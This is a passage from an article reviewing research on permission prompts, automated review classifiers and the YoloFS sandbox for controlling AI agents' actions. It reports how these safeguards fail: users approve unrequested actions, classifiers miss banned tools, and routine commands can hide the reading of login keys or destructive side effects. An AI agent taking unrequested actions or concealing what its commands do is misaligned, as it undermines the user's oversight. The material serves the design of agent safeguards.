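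One group approved or denied every action. A second group had automated review, in which a model had already sorted the actions into those that could run and those that needed the person's approval. Before the day began, the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Every action | Automated review | Written rules |
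|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the system asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The written rules did worst, largely because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and so still had to make most of the decisions during the day. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. All the groups completed most of the required actions, and people in the third group felt no less in control than the others.

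After correction for multiple comparisons, the gap between written rules and approving every action remained statistically significant, but the gap between written rules and automated review did not. Yan also added people to the written-rules group after the original random assignment. Excluding them gave a similar result but left only 16 people in that group.

It is unclear why people with written rules approved so much more. They saw prompts only for categories they had marked "ask", so the groups weren't answering the same requests. They may also have felt that the rules were already protecting them, though the experiment did not test this.

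Some of the approvals were probably sensible. Everyone in the third group who received a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight agreed to it, and many real travellers would too. Yan counts an action as unwanted if the task didn't require it, even if the user might want it. But participants had also answered questions about specific actions before the simulation. In the written-rules group, 56 prompts concerned an unrequested action that the same person had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them.

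Fatigue can't explain much of this. The study took about 11 minutes, and people asked to approve each action saw only 18 prompts, each in plain language. They still let through 40% of the unrequested actions. Fewer and clearer prompts would probably help a developer who faces hundreds a day, but they won't stop people from agreeing to something that looks useful.

### Predicting the user's answer

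Wu and colleagues tried to remove most permission prompts by learning each person's preferences. They showed 205 participants imagined tasks in areas such as health, finance and entertainment, and asked what data an assistant should share to complete them. Participants knew that some tools might be malicious or collect more data than they needed.

People often shared too much or too little for the task, but each person's choices were fairly consistent across similar situations and often resembled those of other participants. The researchers used both patterns to build a predictor of a person's choices. It gives a language model some of the person's earlier decisions as examples, then combines the model's output with the choices of people who answered similarly.

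The predictor matched participants' choices 85.1% of the time. Accuracy was 66.9% with no history for the person, and adding decisions from one to four earlier requests improved it by 10.8%. Accuracy reached 94.4% on high-confidence predictions, but someone else then had to make the less certain decisions.

An agent that made 20 such decisions a day would get about three wrong at 85.1% accuracy and about one wrong at 94.4%. Whether that's acceptable depends on the data, since mistakenly sharing a passport number can do much more harm than sharing a preferred airline. Accuracy here means agreement with what participants chose, so a predictor that copied someone's habit of oversharing would count as accurate.

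This gets worse if a host learns from prompts that people answered in a hurry. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A system that treats them as preferences would then approve the same requests automatically, removing even the small chance that the user notices something wrong.

Automated systems can also misjudge what an action does. Yan built a classifier that reads a tool's name, description and inputs and decides which rules apply to it. In a simulation where the user had banned one kind of action, the classifier failed to block 14% of the tools in the banned category and blocked 4% of the others. Sending doubtful cases to the user cut the share of banned tools it missed to 11% but raised unnecessary prompts from 4% to 7%. When Yan ran the classifier ten times on ten difficult tools, it was inconsistent in how it labeled what five of them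 did.

Those tests used honest descriptions from a deliberately difficult set of tools, and Yan did not test misleading descriptions or prompt injection. Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. Yan also cites a stress test in which automated permission systems missed some dangerous actions when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

### Fewer prompts without more unwanted actions

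The case for prompts is that the user often knows things that no program can check. Only the user may know that an unfamiliar address belongs to their accountant, or that a folder called "old" holds the only copies of family photographs. Prompts also leave the decision to the person who bears the consequences. Anthropic tells Claude Code users to review suggested commands before approving them. In its dispute with Ox over commands in the MCP kits, it also argued that the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change", according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*.

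Yan's results give some support to this view. People who were asked to approve every action stopped 60% of the unrequested ones, all of which would have run without the prompts. But 40% is a high failure rate for a safeguard meant to catch what everything else has missed. Explicit permission deserves much less weight when the prompt hides the effect of a command or arrives after a hundred others, and a company that relies on it should have evidence that users understand what they are approving.

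In Yan's experiment, automated review came closest to reducing prompts without letting through more unwanted actions. It cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10 and sent all seven unrequested actions to the user. People then approved slightly more of those actions than the group that reviewed everything, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The model could only allow an action or ask the user, so flagging a harmless action only added a prompt. However, it was tested on only one script, with nobody trying to deceive it, so catching all seven actions is weak evidence about harder cases.

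Firm rules also helped when people were willing to set them. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions without a prompt, but they also blocked 11 required ones. Private information was the easiest category to ban because no required action in the simulation used it, but participants couldn't have known that in advance, and only ten of the 35 banned it. Yan suggests starting with "ask" and offering a narrower rule once a pattern appears, such as allowing messages to one regular recipient. The user would have to confirm the new rule, so the host would not treat a habit as consent.

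Zhong and colleagues instead postpone many decisions until the user can see what happened. Their system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The agent sees its edits as if they were real, but can't accept them itself. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files changed and lets it return to an earlier state.

Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before an agent accesses sensitive places, which by default include the user's home folder. The prompt names the file and the operation. If a routine build command secretly tries to read a login key, the user sees a request to read the key, whereas an ordinary host would show only the build command.

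The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but they remained pending, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS (99% of the time) and needed less input from the user. These results are promising, but they come from the system's own designers, and a user who skims prompts may also skim the list of changes at the end.

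Postponing the decision works only for actions that the host can undo. YoloFS can restore a deleted file, but it can't recall an email, reverse a payment or delete a document from a stranger's server. For those actions, the host still has to refuse or ask beforehand. It can at least show the recipient, the amount or the file in the prompt, and skip the prompt for edits that are easy to reverse.
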